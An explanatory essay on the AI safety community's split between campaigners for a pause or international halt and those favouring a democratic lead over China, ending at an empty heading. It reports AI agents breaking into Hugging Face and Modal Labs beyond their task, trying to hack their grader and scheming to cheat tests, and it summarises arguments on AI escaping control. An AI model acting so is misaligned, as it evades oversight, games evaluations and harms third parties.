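# The AI Safety Community's Split over the AI Race and Its Ties to Disarmament Campaigns

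## The groups and the question that divides them

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, campaigners, company employees and donors who think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and who work to prevent it. Its members disagree, sometimes bitterly, about competition between states. For example, a government might believe that the AI systems its companies are building could escape human control, and that a rival state will build much the same systems a little later. Members disagree about whether that government should order its companies to stop, slow them down, or speed them up in the hope of reaching the dangerous stage first and with time to spare.

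Halt advocates are the people and groups who want an international stop or prohibition on developing the most powerful AI. They want the government to stop and press its rival to do the same, because they believe a system that nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Pause advocates are halt advocates who would lift the stop once certain conditions are met. Lead strategists also fear a catastrophe from uncontrollable AI, but they believe democracies, chiefly the United States, must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals and use the lead for safety.

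The case is close to the real one. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China, and he sees little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. As for escape, in the summer of 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a repository of open AI models. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

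Three terms recur throughout the dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. If each generation takes less time to build than the last, people who test and correct the systems at human speed fall behind. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process was starting across the industry and had been the main cause of drastically faster progress since roughly that summer. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals might also use its better AI to widen the gap.

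### Why competition might erode caution

Suppose two companies could each spend another six months testing a model before building a stronger one. If both do so, neither falls behind. If only one does, its competitor may take its customers and investors. Neither company can be sure what the other will do, so each has a reason to cut the testing short, even if both would prefer that both test. The same reasoning applies to states, with military and economic power in place of customers.

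In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) had started from the same premise but asked for more. It wanted individual countries, above all the United States, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It also called for a global pause, because it did not expect any country or company to risk its competitive advantage for long while others carried on.

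ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the obstacles to a slowdown: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, the record-breaking stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing, and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China. These obstacles make the pressure to keep racing plausible, but they do not show how much it reduces caution. Amodei thinks that competition can also encourage caution. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits people because of it, and so pushes its competitors to copy it. He concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

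Stopping alone is not obviously futile either. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would give up less this way than by leaving the race permanently. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' intentions, which companies tend not to do.

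### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded and chairs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), posted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the forum LessWrong. Tegmark (2025) divides the community into two camps, and FLI is a party to the dispute between them. The first camp wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or the lack of regulation, so their own company or country should build it first. The second camp says "don't race to superintelligence", typically because its members expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable, or to end in tyranny, the disempowerment of humanity or extinction.

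Tegmark cited two public statements as evidence of the division. In 2023, people from both sides, including Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies to sign it, and none did.

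The second statement is a weaker test of who wants to race than it looks, because people may also refuse to sign out of fear for their jobs or dislike of the remedy. Tegmark mentions someone at a leading company who agreed with the statement but kept quiet for fear of the professional consequences. A commenter who evidently works at OpenAI said they hadn't signed because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy. Tegmark's reply to the first objection is that lawyers and experts can settle the wording once the political will exists.

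In several replies to Tegmark, commenters made the more basic complaint that the division leaves out what many people think. One argued that everyone should try for global coordination while also preparing for a world that rushes ahead, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Another held that humanity is not ready for superintelligence and must not race to it, but that the competitive forces behind the race are extremely hard to stop. Others pointed out that "never build it" and "don't build it until it is safe" are different views, and someone answered that both imply the same course for the next few years. Someone also objected to asking readers, in the title, to pick a side when they might do better to examine a belief. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate post in response, rejects the framing as counterproductive and proposes another.

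One of Tegmark's defenders welcomed the post because it broke up a false alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for a time, and people who do not. That seems fair, since the two groups will ask governments for incompatible things. But the replies show that his scheme confuses two questions: what someone would choose if every developer in the world had to comply, and what they would do if other developers refused. The commenter who wants global coordination but opposes a lone stop answers the first question like Tegmark's non-racers and the second somewhat like his racers. Much of the argument over China is between people who disagree only on the second question.

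Writers also draw the line in different places. *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates those who want regulation and are cautiously hopeful about international cooperation, including FLI, from those who want the United States to beat China and thereby gain time for safety. This is closer to the distinction between halt advocates and lead strategists than Tegmark's division is, because his racers include companies that merely want to beat one another. His non-racers also need not be doves, since he allows that a country that renounces superintelligence may still build powerful, controllable AI tools and use them to seek economic and even military dominance.

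### Where the main organisations stand

Five organisations cover most of the range, and since all of them revised or restated their positions in 2026, the dates matter.

PauseAI, which wants to build a mass movement, now asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually secured by a binding international treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe (MIRI, 2026), so a race to build it would probably have no winner. MIRI has therefore drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), between the United States and China, which other nations would join later. It would restrict large training runs and some kinds of research.

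FLI works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. When the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026, its president and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, responded with *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He called for licences before companies develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. FLI's policy director used softer wording four days later in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), which called for governments to make companies "limit" the practice until research has made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware for verification, or checking that parties to an agreement comply, so that a deal including both China and the United States becomes possible.

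The AI Futures Project, a small group around the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is harder to place. In July 2026 it recommended a verified slowdown between the United States and China, with companies in several countries moving slowly and openly towards superintelligence (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). In that scenario, the international deal came before serious US regulation. By August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it might be better to start in the United States. In December, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) went further and called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States was serious.

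Anthropic's leadership is at the other end of this range, though its position has also shifted. Amodei still rejects a pause, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown, and in November he proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The proposal fits poorly with Tegmark's remark that the racers tend to prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules.

| Organisation | Position | Date | Stated by |
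|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding treaty | 2026 | PauseAI |
| MIRI | Prohibit superintelligence by a US–China agreement open to others | May 2026 | MIRI |
| FLI | Halt or limit recursive self-improvement now; prepare a verified deal with China | September 2026 | Aguirre, Brakel |
| AI Futures Project | Pause soon and seek a deal; if that fails, resume as slowly as the race allows | December 2026 | Lifland |
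| Anthropic's leadership | No pause; slow down, with legal speed limits, and keep the lead over China | November 2026 | Amodei |

The last two rows look similar, and they differ mainly in whether the time researchers still need to make superintelligence safe (T) is shorter than the United States' lead over China (L). If T is smaller than L, the government in the opening case can slow down by itself, finish the safety work and still be ahead. If T is larger, it must win its rival's agreement, give up the lead, or continue development with the safety work unfinished.

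Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development amid fears* (2026) also quotes him as writing that the US lead, L, will limit pacing within democracies. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown and that the lead is far shorter than that, so he considers an agreement with China probably indispensable. Neither has measured T. L is not fixed either. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to "distill" (use as teachers for their own). MIRI thinks comparing L with T hardly matters, because a lead is no protection if whoever finishes first loses control.

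### Two meanings of disarmament

Which of these groups is a natural ally of disarmament campaigners depends on the kind of disarmament. Humanitarian disarmament seeks to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. Campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons take this approach, as do more recent campaigns against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Strategic arms control consists of agreements between rivals that limit weapons to make war less likely, without necessarily abolishing them. Amodei's speed limit belongs with arms control, and ABC News reports that he compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. MIRI's treaty also resembles arms control, although it is a prohibition, like the landmine treaty, and its declared purpose is to reduce the risk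 of human extinction. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented MIRI's case for a treaty by analogy with historical arms control agreements, and the later draft shows their influence. It gives authority to an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. If other methods fail, MIRI would also recognise a right of states to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. A campaigner who judges weapons by what they do to people could share MIRI's wish for a ban and still object to a treaty that two nuclear powers control and that permits armed attack.

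## The case for an international halt

The halt advocates' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can yet reliably control a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence that nobody controls endangers everyone, whoever builds it first.
3. A race to build it shortens the time for learning how to control it.
4. So the race itself must end, and since no competitor is likely to stop alone, it must end by agreement.

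Recent incidents provide some support for the premise about control. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026) reports that AI agents have schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. These incidents show that developers do not fully control their current agents, but it is unclear whether the faults will grow as the systems become more capable or whether engineers will fix them in time.

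MIRI makes the most demanding version of the claim, which its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers create a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. They understand this process much better than the system it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such a system may acquire goals that merely happened to produce good behaviour in training, much as natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar and humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have reason to take resources that people need to live, and that nobody could stop it or get a second attempt at building it safely. MIRI quotes the book's conclusion that building superintelligence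 with "anything remotely like current techniques" leads to human extinction.

The argument is more convincing as a reason for doubt than as a forecast. To get from "training may produce the wrong goals" to near-certain extinction, one must also believe that what developers learn from weaker systems will fail them when they build one that can outwit them. Many researchers don't accept that. According to PauseAI's *FAQ*, AI safety researchers put the probability of a very bad outcome between 2% and 97%, with an average of 30%, while AI researchers in general give a mean of 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI admits that both groups may be biased, since people who fear AI tend to go into safety and people who expect good from it tend to build it. MIRI responds to doubters by asking what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%.

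### What each group has to assume

PauseAI asks for less than MIRI, so it can also assume less. MIRI needs the strong form of the premise about control. On that premise, even a careful developer using present methods would fail, so the premise about time adds little. PauseAI can allow that somebody may solve the control problem. It objects that companies in a race sacrifice safety for competitive advantage before anybody has solved it.

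The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* requires even less of its signatories. It mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties alongside extinction, and it makes public consent a separate condition for lifting its proposed prohibition. Someone who expected superintelligence to be perfectly obedient could therefore sign it, for example because they feared how its owners would use it.

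The conclusion follows from the three premises only if an agreement is achievable and the parties would keep it. Someone who favors keeping a lead in AI could accept all three premises, doubt that China would keep any agreement, and decide that using that lead for safety work is the best available option.

### What would stop, and until when

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. Companies largely ignored it, according to Axios' 2025 article *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*. One objection to the letter was that in practice it applied only to the leading American laboratory, not to Chinese companies that were still catching up.

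FLI's statement of 22 October 2025 would leave existing models alone and prohibit only superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build and control it safely and the public clearly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The statement does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists, or when work on an ordinary frontier model becomes work on superintelligence.

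The brevity probably helped to recruit people who disagree with one another. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their endorsements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discusses how to advance safely towards superintelligence, whereas the actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it at all. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. This is an unusual reading of "prohibition", but the requirement would have much the same effect as long as no company can meet it.

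PauseAI would stop more AI development, and sooner. In October 2024 its proposed limit covered models with more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations during training, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Companies now sell models far more capable than GPT-4, so a limit at GPT-4's level would forbid training similar models. By February 2025 PauseAI had reworded its main demand as a "temporary pause" on training the most powerful general AI systems. Work on narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, could continue. All UN member states would sign the treaty, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of models.

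The pause is meant to be temporary, ending when developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. But PauseAI concedes that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case the training should never resume. Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. Inspectors can find a training run that fills a data centre, but if people could one day train a dangerous model on a home computer, PauseAI thinks governments should consider restricting hardware improvements and the publication of new algorithms.

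MIRI's researchers published their draft agreement in November 2025, and Yudkowsky has little interest in anything less than a treaty. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as calling any result short of an effective treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". In a LessWrong discussion of the draft, *New Report*, participants disagreed about how the halt would end. One complained that the draft has no exit plan. Another replied that its governing body could change the rules once developers produced credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. The first objected that a body that starts approving development is no longer halting it, and that people disagree about what a safety case must show. Some would accept proof that developers can contain a system even if its goals are bad, but MIRI's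 argument suggests that containment would fail against a superintelligence.

The idea reached the US Congress in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence in the US and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. Its definition of superintelligence is wider than FLI's because it includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it.

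| Proposal | What stops | For how long | What lifts the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time, with shared safety rules written meanwhile |
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No end date | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| PauseAI, February 2025 | Training the most powerful general AI systems | "Temporary", no end date | Knowledge of how to build them safely, and democratic control |
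| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Large training runs and some AI research | No end date | A decision by the treaty's governing body |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence; other advanced AI | Permanent for superintelligence | For other advanced AI, a working regulator with rules and reviews |

All of these except the expired letter go further than Amodei's speed limits. When Amodei proposed the limits, Casar objected that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A speed limit gives safety researchers more time, but it does not prevent superintelligence from arriving before they have finished.

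### Why most halt advocates want a mutual halt

PauseAI's standard answer to questions about China is that "we are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", which China would also have to sign. PauseAI thinks it might, because a government that keeps tight control over its society has more to fear from an unpredictable technology, and because an enforced treaty would guarantee that China's rivals stopped too. As evidence, it cites China's early restrictions on chatbots and a UN Security Council meeting on AI at which only China mentioned the possibility of a pause. Both are from 2023, and neither shows that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

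The premise that superintelligence endangers everyone explains why a mutual halt matters. If a system built in China could kill Americans as easily as one built in California, an American halt that leaves Chinese developers at work only changes where the danger comes from. A country that gave up AI alone would also be weaker, because AI well short of superintelligence already brings economic and military power. It would have this disadvantage even if nobody ever built superintelligence, and even if the first country to build it would die with the rest.

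Yudkowsky and Soares want each major power to declare that it is willing to stop, until enough have done so that stopping would put none of them at a disadvantage. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, would start with company leaders agreeing to pause if the others do. The United States and China would then make the same conditional promise, and the rest of the world would follow. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue that the blogger Scott Alexander published in March 2026, a supporter tries to discuss a mutual pause, with each country monitoring the other's data centres, but the opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would be madness. The supporter also claims that China has a stronger incentive to pause than America because China is losing.

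Hardly any advocates of a halt regard a unilateral one as the goal, but some would accept it as a first step. Alexander's supporter therefore slightly overstates the case in insisting that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. PauseAI's proposal urges individual countries, especially the United States, to act now, and the Sanders and Casar bill would bind American companies whatever China did. The bill also directs the US government to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls against superintelligence projects abroad. Sanders told Cappelletti that the United States and China would eventually have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. A lead strategist would ask how long the first country should wait if the second doesn't follow.

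### The search for a constituency

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that the world can ban a technology despite the money and power at stake, citing the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents are encouraging, but states gave up rather little when they renounced blinding lasers, and industry had substitutes for CFCs.

PauseAI thinks politicians lack organised voters who care about catastrophic AI risk and will remember it at an election. It gives the hypothetical example of a member of the European Parliament who believes an expert briefing but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and no voter has written to her about the subject. PauseAI says something similar happened at its Brussels conference in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament,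 agreed with the campaigners and asked for more public support. In Australia, a politician's staff told one volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

These are anecdotes, and "I need more public support" is also a polite way to decline. PauseAI accepts that governments sometimes act without public support, and cites the international moratorium on human cloning as an example. But it argues that cloning did not have comparable incentives behind it, so a halt to AI needs a stronger counterweight.

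The movement for a halt is still small. PauseAI, which started as an online chat server in 2023, reports groups in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and total spending of under $600,000 in its first three years. In mid-2026 it had enough money to last until October, and a donation was expected to add two months. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the British branch's costs at about £100,000 a year and reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. On its news page, PauseAI counted around 500 people at its London march in February 2026, which it called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, but its leaders later gave the figure as 300.

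Geography is another weakness. PauseAI has no organised presence in China, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. One potential donor hesitated for this reason, guessing that American policymakers are about three times as likely as Australian ones to bring about a treaty. Australian volunteers replied that Australia is an American ally and a major trading partner of China, and that neither power would see a proposal from a third country as a surrender to the other.

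Protest is the most visible method. PauseAI argues that peaceful protests shift opinion and policy and that only violent ones backfire. In October 2026, campaigners rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide action, which KQED covered in *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*. The following month, shortly before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in China, organisers called a march in Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one to demand that the two leaders agree to end the AI arms race. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* also announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

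PauseAI leaves most of the lobbying to others, such as ControlAI, a campaign group whose budget PauseAI estimates at about ten times its own. ControlAI briefs legislators and wants them to prohibit superintelligence outright. Its leader, Miotti, urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) not to wait for another "warning shot", an accident bad enough to frighten people but not to destroy them.

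FLI works through public letters and polls. It released its 2025 statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, of whom 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. FLI's Max Tegmark claimed from this that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because people may dislike the lack of regulation and still want their country to win. Polls also don't show how much people care, and by PauseAI's own reasoning, widespread concern has almost no effect until somebody organises it.

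Coalitions are one way to organise support for a halt quickly. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September 2026 more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Unions and churches have far more members than PauseAI, but they also have their own aims. Aims vary within PauseAI too. An organiser in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI, and a sympathiser who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

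### Whether others could capture the movement

This mixture of aims makes one objection from within the AI safety community especially awkward. Critics argue that campaigners are building political will for a treaty but are not very skilled politicians, and that political will nobody firmly controls tends to attract more skilled ones, who may use it for something else. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways and which the railways arguably ended up using to suppress competition.

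An AI version might begin with the leading companies setting up a consortium to regulate themselves. The consortium wins seats on the panel that decides which AI research is allowed. The panel blocks everyone else's research but exempts the companies' own work as "safety research". The public believes there is a halt while the most dangerous work continues. In another version, politicians turn the movement against American AI alone and leave China with the lead. Campaigners can repeat that they want a global treaty, but their supporters may not insist on one.

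Defenders of the movement reply that the right comparison is with no regulation, and that even a captured regulator might be an improvement on that, because a cartel races less than an open market does. That is a fair point about speed, but a cartel would be richer and better connected than its members are today, and so harder to regulate properly later. The defenders' stronger reply is that public anger about AI is growing anyway, over jobs, copyright and data centres, and that others will organise it around something else if nobody organises it around catastrophic risk. The critic who presented the objection on LessWrong still supports campaigning for a halt, and regards capture as a danger to plan for.

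PauseAI makes a single demand so that any change to it is easy to notice. It is non-partisan, and its national chapters use the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. It also draws on experience from other movements. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a colleague who had worked on climate campaigns within minutes recognised the risk of a sham consortium and gave examples from corporate greenwashing.

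Most of these measures protect the organisation, whereas the railways captured a government agency after the reformers had won. A licence over PauseAI's name would not help once officials and companies were negotiating exemptions. By then, the law or treaty itself would have to guard against capture by specifying who sits on the panel, what counts as safety research, and what evidence would allow development to resume. PauseAI expects policy organisations to write those rules. MIRI's draft leaves the decision about what evidence is sufficient to its governing body, so a company or government that wants the halt to end early would have an obvious reason to put pressure on that body.

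## The case for keeping a democratic lead

A mutual halt requires rivals to agree to stop and then do so. Those who favor keeping a democratic lead doubt that such an agreement will come in time, so they plan for not having one. They think somebody will build powerful AI, because the method is widely known and the rewards are enormous. If an authoritarian state built it first, it could watch and manipulate its own people more thoroughly than any past regime, and might be able to dominate other countries. A democracy with a lead could use part of it to work on safety, and could negotiate with its rivals from a stronger position.

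The size of the lead matters because eight months of testing and repairs would leave a country with a twelve-month lead still ahead, but would put one with a two-month lead six months behind. Someone who reasons this way can fear uncontrollable AI as much as PauseAI does and still want export controls on chips, more data centres and tighter security at AI companies, because each may add months to the lead. This argument depends on the leader using that time for safety, but a government or company that has raced hard for an advantage might prefer to keep it.

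### From *Situational Awareness* to the entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that superintelligence would follow soon afterwards because companies could run huge numbers of these artificial researchers at once. To show what a lead might be worth in war, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a few decades' technological advantage destroyed a large Iraqi army while suffering few losses. If superintelligence compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a country slightly ahead in AI could soon have an advantage of that size. The weakness of this analogy is that the coalition had already built its weapons and moved them to the Gulf, whereas a lead in research gives no military advantage until factories have turned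 it into equipment.

Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety reasons. If the United States had a comfortable lead, it could give up some of it at the most dangerous stage to put more work into controlling its systems. He especially feared a very close race, perhaps after Chinese spies had stolen a key model, in which neither side could be careful without falling behind. Much of the essay is therefore about security at AI companies. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clearly winning. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, in exchange for rules on safety and on the technology's spread.

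In October 2024 Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. His current guess at the best approach was an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, a little like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its remaining rivals would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than competing. In this passage Amodei is more concerned with keeping autocracies from overpowering democracies than with preventing accidents. His plan requires a nuclear-armed rival to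 accept permanent inferiority without fighting.

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company held back, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, the autocracies would continue. But he thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied autocracies the chips they needed. This would give democracies a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party using AI to seize power, though he also listed democratic governments and AI companies as dangers.

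### Deterrence instead of dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) argues against seeking a lead that nobody can challenge. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state on the verge of superintelligence threatens its rivals because it may be able to disarm them if it keeps control of the system, and they may die along with it if it loses control. They conclude that its rivals will act before either happens, by spying on the project, sabotaging its training runs with cyberattacks and, if that fails, bombing its data centres.

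Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it already described the position of the great powers. They criticised proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, because rivals could easily see and attack such a large facility. To keep the standoff stable, they proposed that states make clear what would provoke sabotage and build data centres away from cities. They also wanted advanced chips and dangerous models kept from terrorists, and more chips and drones made in the United States.

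Weeks earlier, Wang had told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His two views are compatible if winning means staying competitive rather than getting too far ahead for China to catch up.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because progress towards superintelligence happens largely in software and is harder to recognise than a missile launch, so a rival might attack too late or on a false alarm. MIRI's draft treaty would also permit attacks on data centres, but to enforce a prohibition that states had agreed on. Still, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang identify a real danger in the plans of 2024. China's reasons to strike grow stronger as the United States approaches an unassailable lead.

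### What export controls are for

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture, so the United States and its allies can slow China's AI projects by refusing to sell it the chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are meant to lengthen L, the American lead, without American companies having to go faster. There is some evidence that shortages hurt. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that bans on chip shipments were his problem and money never had been. He also said the bans forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Those figures are old, and the handicap can shrink if Chinese companies write more efficient software, smuggle chips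 or rent them abroad. Anthropic has long wanted tighter controls, a position Semafor contrasted in 2025 with that of Microsoft and Nvidia. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the premise behind the controls, that whoever first builds roughly human-level AI wins.

### The staff letter of July 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic was still arguing that democracies should widen their lead. It published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies had a commanding lead and one in which the Chinese Communist Party was competitive near the frontier. To bring about the first, it wanted policymakers to tighten controls on computing power, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies. It warned that the chance to lock in the lead might not last long.

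A month later, Anthropic was discussing a pause. It reported that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years before, and that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. According to Scientific American, it suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

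On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities.

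*Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week later, on 28 July, with 1,134 signatures on the first day. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. According to the think tank IFP, the letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, not for anyone to do so yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these means as tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

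That modesty allowed people with very different aims to support the letter. Someone who wants democracies to keep their lead could sign because an international effort might one day bind China, and someone who wants a halt could see it as a step towards a treaty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, endorsed the letter and called it the most important open letter in years (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). IFP has since turned the idea into recommendations. One is that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance.

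Amodei had not changed his mind about China. In a statement on openly available models shortly before the letter came out, he repeated his warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States (Willison 2026). He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

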